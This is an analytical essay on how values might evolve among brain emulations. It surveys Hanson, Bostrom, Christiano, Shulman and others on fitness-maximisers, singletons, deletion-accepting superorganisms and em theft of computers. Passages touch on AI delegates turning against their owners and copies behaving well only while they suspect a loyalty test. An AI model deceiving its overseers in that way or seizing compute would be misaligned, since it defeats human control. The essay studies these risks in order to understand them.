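Hanson described this process in 1994. By "values" he means all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions, which he thinks natural selection shaped. The taste for comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship helped our ancestors raise descendants in the conditions they faced. Conditions have since changed too fast for selection to keep up over human generations, and Hanson regards Europe's shrinking populations as a temporary result. Copying would let selection catch up, because an em lineage could pass through many generations while the world changed only a little. A copy also inherits all of its original's values, whereas a child picks up many of its values from other people.

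Lenders would speed this up. Investors who pay for new copies want their loans repaid, so they will look for capable people with what Hanson calls "extreme and pliable" values. He mentions that someone could also change an em's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, rerunning the experiment from the same saved state until it works. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. Copying might add to the variety. According to Hanson, identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and an em with a million copies would have even more reason to differ.

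Hanson expects that after many rounds of copying, most ems will belong to the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on what they spend, whether on copies, training or rest. Ems who copy themselves just because they like having many copies would be numerous for a while, then fall behind because too few of the copies earn back their cost. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind too. Some leisure would survive, since rested ems work better, but "frills", Hanson's word for consumption that doesn't pay for itself in later output, would disappear. Children would probably go too, because even if engineers learned to emulate a growing brain, a child would cost far more than another adult with a fresh outlook. Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest one for ems to lose.

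Attitudes to death would also shift. Suppose running a copy for a year costs $10,000, and a speculative project gives each copy a one in ten chance of earning $200,000 and otherwise earns nothing. A clan that assigns a thousand copies to such projects spends $10 million and can expect about $20 million back, but around 900 of the copies run out of money and lose their hardware. An em who saw each of those endings as a death would turn the project down. Hanson imagines other ems who would mind ending this way about as much as forgetting a party because they were too drunk. They would accept the project, and their clan could expect to double its money. After enough such projects, most ems would share their attitude.

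Selection would not reward every gamble, however. The thousand copies face separate risks, so the clan's total is fairly predictable, unlike the fortune of a lineage that bets everything on one event. Hanson's mailing-list message *Evolved Preferences* (1997) summarised work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors win out when reproduction is asexual. The winners are patient, hold beliefs close to the truth and have logarithmic utility, which means they value every doubling of their wealth equally. For example, suppose a bet on a coin toss triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails, so that each dollar returns $1.50 on average. A lineage that stakes everything each time has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten tosses. A lineage that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, the share that maximises expected logarithmic utility, multiplies its wealth by 1.5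 on heads and by 0.75 on tails. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it is about 360 times as rich as when it started.

### Selection for saving

Hanson's general claim that values evolve to favour growth draws on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, a paper by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990). In their model, population size depends on people's choices, and natural selection acts on the preferences behind those choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness the available resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People in this equilibrium act as if they cared about every future generation's welfare per head as much as their own. They therefore follow the golden rule of saving, which Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* as the saving rate that gives the highest level of consumption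 that can last across generations.

The production function from the wage example shows how the rule works. If technology and the number of workers stay fixed and machines wear out at a constant rate, consumption per head eventually settles at a level proportional to

(1 − s) × s^(2/3)

where s is the share of output that people save. The expression is largest when s is 40%. A lineage that saves only 20% ends up with about a sixth less to consume, because it has too few machines. A lineage that saves 60% ends up with about an eighth less, because it spends so much of its output on replacing the machines it has. Selection in the model therefore works against misers as well as spendthrifts.

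Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, although some Asian countries come closer. This may be because the model leaves out something important, such as risks that hit everybody at once, or because selection has been too slow to adjust human preferences to modern conditions. In the second case, copying would remove that delay. Hansson and Stuart also found that selection favours different preferences in different environments, so ems in different trades might end up with different characters.

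In his later *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson goes beyond thrift and expects our distant descendants, biological or artificial, to simply know that they want more descendants. He argues that human desires are a mess of habits that promoted reproduction only indirectly, and that a mind with this explicit goal could plan better in a varied and changing world. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. A mind that spends everything on gaining resources and making more copies is a fitness-maximiser.

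### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two scenarios in which minds keep becoming more complex and productive while everything we value about them disappears. He doesn't predict either one. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution will go this way by default or that it won't. He is arguing against the view that, because evolution has led from microbes to literature, it will keep improving things.

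That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that life died out on 99.9% of planets before it produced anyone able to think about its history. Everyone who could think about it would live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. Also, even if past progress was inevitable, it could still stop.

In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls the mindless outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to separate an em's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An em that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module. It can hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to study its goals and manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. Some ems would rather do these things for themselves, but they are less efficient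 and lose out over time. The result may be a highly intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom compares its larger structures to corporations and states, which we value only for what they do for people, but this economy would have no people left to benefit. He has no objection to minds made of silicon, as long as they are conscious and their welfare matters.

Bostrom concedes that modules may work well only in bundles about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module. But human minds may be built as they are only because neurons are slow and nobody can copy or rewire them, and those limits would not apply to ems. Splitting a mind into modules would also take much more neuroscience than making the first ems, since engineers could copy a brain without knowing what each part does. Hanson's 1994 essay places this splitting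 at the end of the em era, beyond which he finds it particularly hard to project anything.

In the second scenario, all work and no fun, ems stay conscious, but the activities that people enjoy for their own sake, such as jokes, games, love, art and sport, become rare or vanish. Those activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help ems. The fittest life might be endless repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This scenario needs no new science, because ordinary selection among whole ems could produce it. Hanson already describes part of this loss in his account of frills.

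It is less clear that the work would be joyless. Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition might favour digital minds that focus better, enjoy their work more or are more afraid of doing it badly. Selection could therefore remove play and leave a population that loves its job. Whether or not such lives would be worth living, a world with only one kind of pleasure would be much poorer than ours.

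### Why play and art might not pay their way

Human values survive today partly because people don't reproduce as fast as they could. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible should probably donate all the sperm he can, and a woman should donate eggs, but hardly anyone does. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our inclinations evolved for different conditions and no longer maximise our descendants. If technology and society stopped changing, people would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Some groups already reproduce much faster than others. Hutterite women, whose religious community opposes birth control, have nine children on average. Hanson agrees, writing in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that our descendants will see our lives as dominated by false beliefs and by values that do not help us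 survive.

But the disequilibrium can't be the whole explanation for play and art, because people were dancing and joking in the Stone Age. A common theory is that such behaviour is a costly signal. Only someone with a quick mind can be reliably funny, just as only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail. If ems also needed to advertise their qualities, they might keep the arts for that purpose.

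Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but ems would reproduce by copying. Second, ems might have less wasteful ways to prove their worth. A bank already prefers account statements to an expensive watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, many costly displays have no value in themselves, and any that ems kept might be of this kind. At potlatches, ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

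Hanson has since found a reason to expect more variety. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, which tries to make a good impression while the rest of the mind makes the decisions. People declare values partly to show who their allies are, and different alliances need different values to unite them. Highly evolved minds might therefore still treat various things as sacred, even if some part of them wanted only influence over the future. But Hanson adds that the gap between what people profess and what they do has to shrink as others watch them more closely. If auditors could read an em's mind, ems would have to hold their professed values sincerely or prove their loyalty in some other way, which the same auditors would make easy.

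### Falling behind while growing richer

Bostrom calls a mind that keeps consciousness and enjoys such things for their own sake a eudaemonic agent. Fitness-maximisers could outcompete eudaemonic agents in two ways. They could take eudaemonic agents' property until no such agents are left, or they could grow faster, so that eudaemonic agents survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

The second sense is compatible with great prosperity. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and double it every two months, while fitness-maximisers start with 1% and double theirs every month. This could happen if both earn the same return but eudaemonic agents spend half of it on play, art and friends. In the table, total wealth starts at 100.

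| Months | Eudaemonic agents | Fitness-maximisers | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 792 | 64 | 93% |
| 12 | 6,336 | 4,096 | 61% |
| 18 | 50,688 | 262,144 | 16% |
| 24 | 405,504 | 16,777,216 | 2% |

After two years, the eudaemonic agents are 4,096 times richer than at the start and spend 4,096 times as much on the things they enjoy, but they own only about 2% of the total. If the eudaemonic agents had begun with 99.9%, the fitness-maximisers would have overtaken them less than seven months later than in the table. Hanson warned of the same outcome in 1994, telling readers who would not want many copies of themselves to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

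Bostrom regards even this outcome as a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. The size of the loss depends on where the new wealth comes from. If fitness-maximisers build factories that would not otherwise exist and trade with everyone else, eudaemonic agents may benefit. Bostrom accepts this in principle, and suggests that property-owning robots with no feelings might do more good than harm by enlarging the economy. But no economy can keep doubling every month. Once growth reaches its limits, the owners of the remaining land and energy decide how those resources are used, and in the example nearly all of those owners are fitness-maximisers.

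Bostrom also concedes in a footnote that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the loss to resources that eudaemonic agents did not own at the start. These agents might even claim some new territory before their more efficient rivals reached the rest. This brings him close to Hanson on what secure property could do for people already alive. But Bostrom also counts the loss of all the good lives that unclaimed resources could have supported, so the outcome looks far worse to him.

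### Why buying and selling might not be enough

An economist might say that eudaemonic agents need no special help. People who value play can spend their own money on it, and today's governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would work as well in a world of emulated minds.

The first is theft. Fitness-maximisers might seize property in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose on balance because they are less productive. Like Hanson, he thinks alliances would include both kinds of agent, and some eudaemonic agents might end up on the winning side. If mind-scanning let allies bind themselves permanently, those agents could be safe for good.

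Value drift is the second reason. For a eudaemonic population to last, its members must either live forever without changing what they want or pass their preferences on unchanged. If some become fitness-maximisers, at least as many fitness-maximisers must become eudaemonic. Even slow drift could be enough to displace the eudaemonic population. Suppose there are no fitness-maximisers at first, but each month a thousandth of eudaemonic wealth passes to agents who have come to care only about growth. If the two groups' wealth doubles at the same rates as in the earlier example, the new group holds half of all wealth after about 17 months.

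Bostrom's third reason is the free-rider problem. A million people may all want the distant future to contain minds that love music. Each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. The music-loving minds then disappear, although everyone would have preferred a deal in which they all paid a share.

Ems' values could drift even if every copy were perfect. A computer can check that a copy is identical to the original before running it, and Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. But passing this check doesn't determine what the copy will want after a century of work, a new mental ability, a module borrowed from someone else or an unusually persuasive book. An em could appoint an earlier copy of itself to reverse changes that it would have rejected beforehand, but ems that accepted such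 restraints would still compete with others that didn't. A ban on all experiments might prevent more of these changes, but it would result in what Bostrom calls a fossilised world.

Checking also fails if some of the first ems already have the wrong values, because perfect copying would preserve those values. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure to make more. He sees no practical and ethical way to keep such people out of the population, so he concludes that prevention can only supplement something else.

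### Whether only a singleton could stop it

If a society can't prevent fitness-maximisers from appearing, it can try to change which minds prosper. Laws and institutions already affect who does well, and a government could use them to favour eudaemonic agents, for instance by taxing outsourcing. Bostrom argues that a single country can't sustain this for long. Its policy makes it less productive than countries that care only about growth, so selection among countries undoes what the policy achieved among individuals. The groups of agents in the table could equally be groups of countries. A government that saw the trend might also abandon its policy well before any rival overtook it.

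Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could accept slower growth without losing out to outside competitors, because it would have none. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a moral code so widespread that it enforced itself. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny, and he leaves open whether anyone should try to create one now.

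History offers some support for the part of the argument about rival powers. Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land and so outnumbered them when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Probably few people would have chosen this outcome, and nobody could choose it for everyone.

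However, Assadi thinks a singleton is only one way to prevent such a future. A world government or strong agreements between states could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. If defence were much easier than attack, a community could also ignore its faster-growing neighbours and live as it liked. Bostrom might count the agreements as a kind of singleton, but he could not count the defended community, which would have many rivals. With only 2% of the world's wealth, that community could still keep its concert halls open, though it could not stop its neighbours from taking everything that nobody yet owned.

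Assadi also shows how to put a lower bound on the risk, assuming that competition decides the future if all three safeguards fail. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it have failed, must put the risk at one in eight or higher. If each has an 80% chance of holding, the minimum falls below 1%. Dismissing the risk therefore requires being very confident that at least one safeguard will hold. Assadi doesn't settle how bad a future decided by competition would be.

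Hanson agrees with much of Bostrom's account of the problem but rejects his solution. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that a world government would change which traits selection favours without ending selection. If a democracy decided who could reproduce, evolution would favour those who were good at influencing the democracy. The only way out he sees is for a strong government covering all of civilisation to slow change almost to a standstill. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting while it clung to its old values, and he doesn't think keeping them is worth that risk.

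His objection has some force against Bostrom's proposal. A rule that rewarded eudaemonic minds would also reward minds that passed the official test without being eudaemonic. Bostrom can reply that a singleton could allow experiments and step in when one went wrong, rather than prevent all change. But it would then have to keep its inspectors honest for as long as selection continued.

Hanson is also more tolerant of descendants with different values. On Overcoming Bias, he wrote that people need to worry about richer rivals only if their own nature or tastes conflict with productivity more than other people's do, and that absolute income matters more than relative income for many goods. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) criticised a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares along similar lines. He argues that if we had reason to expect a mind to be joyless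 and murderous merely because selection or training had changed it, we would have to fear all our changed descendants, including the human ones. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds.

This is a good answer to people who treat all change as loss, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who would welcome very strange descendants if they were conscious and enjoyed their lives. Eudaemonic agents also meet Hanson's condition for worrying about richer rivals, because their tastes conflict with productivity. Hanson and Bostrom differ mostly over whether competition would remove consciousness and enjoyment, and whether that loss would be bad enough to justify a power that could prevent it.

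### Competing now and choosing later

A different reply is that people could compete as hard as anyone without letting the competition decide what they want. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposes this in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking, learning, arguing and working out what one values. Competition includes making money, campaigning for office and fighting wars. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to pause the competition while they deliberate, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggests that they could instead let AI systems compete for them. The systems would earn money and keep Alice and Bob safe while they took their time deliberating, and the two could then decide how to use whatever the systems had gained.

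In the wealth example, the eudaemonic agents fell behind because they spent half of their returns. If their delegates instead reinvested 99% and left 1% for play, the agents would still own nearly 99% of everything after two years. They would have to live modestly at first, but within a year, 1% of their faster-growing returns would buy more than they could have bought by continuing to spend half and growing more slowly.

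The plan depends on loyal delegates. Christiano warns that if people can compete only by empowering AI systems that want to compete, those systems will eventually compete with their owners too. Ems would be risky delegates because, as Hanson argues, lenders would have chosen them for their drive to accumulate. An em running at a thousand times human speed would also live through 2,000 subjective years in those two calendar years, long enough for its goals to change a great deal. Owners could keep checking their delegates, but this would take time and money, and owners who checked less would grow faster.

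Christiano also worries that Alice and Bob, who need to talk to each other to think well, could use those conversations to manipulate each other. If they think slowly while competition speeds up, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement, and so have less reason to offer fair terms. He is also concerned about losing the discipline that competition provides. A community with absurd beliefs normally loses ground to better-informed ones, but if its delegates protected its wealth perfectly, it could spend an enormous fortune on projects that nobody really liked.

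Wei Dai, whose earlier writing influenced the post, takes that worry much further in a comment under it. He suggests that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars and grew rich. People also use beliefs to show which group they belong to, so beliefs can drift as clothing fashions do, and without competition this drift might go uncorrected. He would expect people to lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. The same drift could affect a singleton, which would have no rivals to expose its mistakes.

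Christiano's own guess is about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thinks competition might prevent perhaps half of the easier mistakes and few of the harder ones. Neither of them derives these figures from a model. Christiano doubts that permanent decline is common, and says that many cases with a lot of backsliding seem to involve threats of violence or failures of property rights.

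## The case that copies would merge into single-minded groups

Bostrom argued that ems' values would drift even if every copy were perfect, because a century of work changes a mind. Resets could prevent this. An employer who trusts an em today could save it, run copies of it for a week at a time, and delete each copy before it changed much. But the copies may object to being deleted. The independent scholar Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that ems who don't object would have a large enough advantage to dominate an unregulated economy. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems who will each accept deletion for the sake of the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of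 a body.

### What deletion makes possible

People get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep for a third of their lives. A superorganism would save an em often enough to find the moment at which it works best, then start every short task from that save. Each copy would do its task and end, and an equally fresh copy would take over the hardware. Shulman thinks this could raise output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, a lawyer might first spend a day reading the documents in a lawsuit and sleep on them. The group would then save her again and run fifty copies, each of which drafts one section of the reply. Hanson's plumber used copies similarly. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs", expects them to do most of the work and puts the saving at a factor of two or three.

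That gain comes only once, but better training could keep adding to it. Unlike a school, a superorganism could teach the same mind many times from the same starting point. It could train thousands of copies of one em by different methods, test them, start the next round from the best and delete the rest. If each round made the best copy 2% more productive, 35 rounds would double its output. The group could also alter the emulation itself to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so finding the few useful ones would ruin a great many minds. Some discoveries would work only on the brain they came from, so rivals could not use them and the group's lead would grow.

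The group could also test loyalty by offering copies a bribe or leaving them alone with an unlocked till, and inspecting their software while they decide. The results apply to every other copy of the same saved mind, so one round of tests could vet a million guards. They hold only while the copies remain similar to that saved mind, which is why Shulman's ems agree to end after a limited time.

Copies like these could cooperate without courts. For example, a clan that limits its numbers to keep its wages high has to stop members from making extra copies of themselves. Ordinary ems might need a law to stop them, but members of a superorganism would refrain because they want the group to profit.

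### Who would agree to it

Ems could accept deletion for several reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity. By this he meant the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to their past and future selves. Someone who agrees may feel that an em loses only a day when last night's copy replaces it. Others may think deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life.

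A 2009 survey of philosophers gives some idea of how common the first view is. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports that 931 of 1,972 invited faculty members completed it. The survey asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere out of new matter. About 36% of the faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. Few people were sure. Among all 3,226 respondents, including students and others outside the invited group, only 13.1% firmly accepted survival, according to the breakdown Econlib (2009) posted.

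The survey's organisers repeated the question in 2020 with a broader group. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 35% of 1,575 respondents favoured survival and 40% favoured death. The broader group explains at least some of the difference, since support for survival stayed at 36% in departments comparable to the earlier ones. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to an em's situation. Only 27% thought the person would survive, and 54% thought the person would die.

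These minorities are large enough for Shulman's argument, because a few willing people could supply any number of copies. Ems would also be more willing than philosophers in general, because people who regard uploading as death will seldom volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain. Respondents who thought a person could survive uploading were also much more likely to think a person could survive the teletransporter.

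The surveys cover an easier case. The traveller steps out of the machine with every memory intact, whereas an em deleted after a week's work leaves behind only copies that never lived through that week. Shulman acknowledges that the question covers a person's future selves and not other copies. An opinion about a thought experiment also doesn't show what someone would do with ten minutes left to live. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, calls the ending of copies a potentially huge source of conflict, because each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. A superorganism could reduce this problem by choosing saves whose copies had gone through with deletion in earlier trials.

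A group of copies could also use training to strengthen its members' loyalty to one another. Even an em who cares only about its own future selves has a reason to want this. If it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, it will do best when each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

### Why thin margins would favour them

Competition would tend to drive out ems who object to deletion. Suppose an ordinary em earns $10,000 a year and spends all of it on hardware. A superorganism whose copies accept deletion, and so do 10% more work on the same hardware, earns $11,000 per em. It spends the surplus on more copies, which lowers the price of work. After a 5% drop, the superorganism still earns $10,450 per em, but an em who refuses deletion earns $9,500, which no longer covers its hardware, even though nobody has attacked it or broken a contract.

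In this example an advantage of 10% is enough, and Shulman thinks the real advantage could be several times larger. He concludes that superorganisms of some kind would make up most of the em population unless a government prevented it. He also concludes that a government that did so would risk losing ground to less strict countries.

### A war that one side can afford

Indifference to deletion could also make war more likely, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an attacker that doesn't mind the losses. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Attacking would be irrational for people who care about their own survival, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would also lose 90% of its copies, but it could use what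 it had captured to build new hardware and replace them as fast as the hardware was built. If its population doubled every month, it would be back to full size in a little over three months.

Self-concerned ems with safe backups might also think a war worth the risk, so they may differ less from a superorganism than it first appears. A superorganism would also have things to lose. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to fear war for the destruction it causes even if they don't fear death, and a retaliating power could target the group's factories or stored backups. But if both powers were superorganisms, each would know that the threat of heavy casualties would not restrain the other, and each would have a reason to strike first.

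### Tyrants and treaties

A state could copy one reliable em billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, and replace each officer with a fresh copy before it had second thoughts, whereas dictators today have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Shulman imagines as many as one such officer for each of the other residents. The officers could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or uphold a liberal constitution, but they could just as easily keep an appalling government in power permanently.

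Watching everyone would take up half of the state's hardware if the officers ran at the same speed as the people they watched. A state with rivals could hardly spare that much, though it could check one resident in a hundred at random. A singleton, with no rivals, could watch everyone indefinitely.

The writer Holden Karnofsky takes this worry further, suggesting that whoever runs the settlement of space could house digital people in virtual environments that reset whenever society starts to change, and so fix its values for billions of years. Hanson quotes him in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021). In the discussion that followed, Hanson argued that a regime could last that long only if it governed all of civilisation or if its territory were far easier to defend than to attack, whether or not it used resets. Karnofsky found those conditions plausible enough to worry about. He added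 that a regime could reset its people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would help it compete with societies that allowed change.

Resets could also make treaties enforceable. Suppose two hostile powers, each run by its own superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology. Neither will admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories, because the inspectors might leave with military secrets. Shulman proposes a joint team of copies from both groups, which runs inside a program whose code both sides can read. Every member can examine what the team's sensors record, and each has a separate way to alert the outside world to a violation. The team's messages are public and too short to hide a coded message. After the inspection, the team returns to its saved state, so none of its members remembers what the laboratory contained. A coalition that extended such inspections to more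 groups could eventually become a singleton.

Hanson accepts smaller versions of this idea. In *The Age of Em*, two ems who don't trust each other with a secret can each put a copy into a "safe", a sealed system that gives out only a single yes or no. Police spurs can read private files, report any crime they find and then end. He also thinks such methods would make strong central rulers more feasible than they are among humans. These schemes depend on computers that don't leak and on proof that the copies that saw the secrets no longer exist.

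Shulman argues that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, which raises the risk of a permanent singleton with bad values but lowers the risk of unchecked competition. He expects superorganisms to want a singleton, because competition would force them to accept alterations that raised output even at some risk of madness or changed values. But competition would keep changing them until they formed one. He therefore suggests selecting and testing the first ems with great care, so that any singleton their copies formed would be closer to human values.

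### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. Two friends who both want to meet can still fail to coordinate and wait in different cafés, while strangers who care nothing for each other coordinate every day through prices and contracts. It also matters which values the group shares. A commenter on the post pointed out that ems who all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value.

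Hanson also argues that larger groups share values less. The parts of one brain have much the same values, members of a family or species less so, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If ems made it easier to share values, the most successful groups should be somewhat larger than today's, but not necessarily as large as a whole civilisation. He suspects Shulman thinks of values as a small file that stays the same in every copy. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from skills and habits, so that copies who adapt to different work come to want different things. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of effort.

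This evidence comes mostly from creatures that are not copies of one another. The cells of a human body, however, share nearly all their genes, and some thirty trillion of them cooperate, with cancer as the main exception, which supports Shulman's comparison. But a liver cell can specialise without changing the genes that give it a common interest with the rest of the body, whereas an em's values may change as it learns a new trade.

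Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could provide most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. Before an em makes a copy, it can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Since the copy remembers agreeing, it can't complain that somebody else set the terms. For centuries, farmers lived under a similar rule, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land might starve. Competition would select for people who keep such bargains peacefully, but Hanson expects this to require far less selection than devotion to a group would. Ems would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and applying the same law among copies of one person would cost little more.

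A weakness of these contracts is that nobody can punish an em after it has ended. The owner of the hardware can switch it off on time, but a resentful copy could ruin its last hour of work first. A client would soon notice a badly drafted legal document, but a guard who let someone in, or an inspector who overlooked a hidden laboratory, might not be caught for years. Contracts therefore look good enough for most commercial work, while loyalty would matter more in armies, police forces and treaty inspections.

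Hanson doubts that anyone could increase loyalty without sacrificing something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams. He still expects strong ties between copies. In *The Age of Em*, ems trust their clans more than we trust our families, and need strong policies against nepotism. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quotes a passage suggesting that copies who openly disagree are more likely to see each other as different people. Caplan thinks ems would be more like robots and would identify mainly with their owners' interests.

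### What resets cost

Hanson's other objection is that resets destroy what copies learn. Suppose an em gets 1% better at its job every week. After a year without resets, it is about 68% more productive (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68) than an em that goes back to the same save every Monday. Its average advantage over the year is 30%.

If fresh copies halve the cost of work, as they do at the lower end of Hanson's range, the group that resets to a saved copy is ahead at first. An em that keeps learning catches up after about 70 subjective weeks, or 12 hours at a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects minds to grow rigid with age, so the learner's progress would slow at some point, but a group that never updated its saved copy would probably fall behind long before then.

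The group could avoid this by promoting a trained copy. While the workers restart every Monday, one trainee learns without resets. Every 13 weeks the group tests the trainee's loyalty and, if the trainee passes, makes it the new template from which the workers start. Suppose a full test takes 1,000 weeks of em labour, perhaps because a thousand copies each spend a week in staged situations. The table shows average output per em over the first year, with the original save's output set to 1.

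| New template | Before the cost of tests | Group of 1,000 ems | Group of 1 million ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every 26 weeks | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Every 13 weeks | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Every 4 weeks | 1.28 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| No resets and no tests | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Replacing the template every 13 weeks saves three-quarters of the learning that resets would otherwise destroy, before subtracting the resources used for tests. In the small group, tests use up much of this gain, and testing every four weeks leaves the group worse off than keeping its first save. In the large group, the same tests use almost no resources per em. This gives big groups an advantage, which supports Shulman's argument.

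That advantage assumes that all million ems do the same job. If they are spread evenly over a thousand trades, each trade needs its own trainee and tests, and the group does no better than a thousand separate groups of 1,000. Using one template for every trade would avoid this, but Hanson warns that the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and that there may be no easy way to merge the specialists into one mind. In a note added to the post, he accepts that training has a natural scale, so workers who do the same range of tasks would be copies of one highly trained em and find it somewhat easier to coordinate. He sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

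Promotion also lets some drift back in, because each new template has had 13 weeks to change. If every test has a 2% chance of missing a serious change of loyalty, the chance that at least one gets through is about a third after 20 promotions. Those promotions span five years of the em's life, which pass in less than two days at a thousand times human speed. If a change did get through, all the workers would share it, so probably nobody in the group would notice.

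### What would decide the dispute

The most important unknown is how fast an em's loyalties change compared with its skills. If a copy could learn for ten years before its loyalties changed, a group could leave its workers alone for most of that time and lose very little. If a few weeks changed them, the group would have to choose between loyalty and skill. Another unknown is how much of what a worker learns can be written down. A programmer who ends on Friday can leave working code and comments for Monday's copy, but a negotiator may find it harder to write down a feel for the other side.

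Research on human workers could give early estimates of how quickly people improve at a job and how much their output varies within a day. Other facts, such as whether ems who had agreed to deletion would still accept it at the end, could be learned only from the first ems. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it represents loyalty, so early groups might have to judge their members by behaviour alone. A copy that suspected a test could then behave well until it was over. The ability to merge what separate copies had learned would help Shulman's case most, since one template could then serve many trades.

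Without merging, single-minded groups might grow no larger than one trade. Hanson finds this reassuring because an economy has thousands of trades. But soldiers and police officers do similar enough work that copies of one template could make up a whole army. A government with such an army would not need workers in other trades to share its aims.

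## The case that safety depends on computer security

A loan to a new em, a treaty inspector that forgets what it saw and an army copied from one template all depend on owners being able to control their computers. Whether they can is the main question in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014). Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Anders Sandberg studied future technologies at Oxford. They argue that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can essentially enforce their ownership of CPU cycles, meaning time on a computer's processor, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if those cycles are easy to steal.

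Hanson's case for peace depends on the first condition. A court can order a thief to return a computer only if somebody notices the theft and finds the thief.

### Why theft would matter more than it does now

A criminal who takes over a company's servers today can use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. A criminal who had an em could also run copies of it on those servers, and each copy would be another worker who could help break into more machines.

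Suppose each stolen machine runs one em, who seizes R more machines on average before the owner recovers the first. If thieves start with 100 machines and R is 0.8, they take another 80, then 64, and so on, and the total never exceeds 500. If R is 1.2, the twentieth round alone brings in about 3,800 machines and the fortieth about 147,000. Defenders can therefore contain the thefts without stopping every one, as long as they keep R below one. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread by the same rule. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines the most immediate version of this danger.

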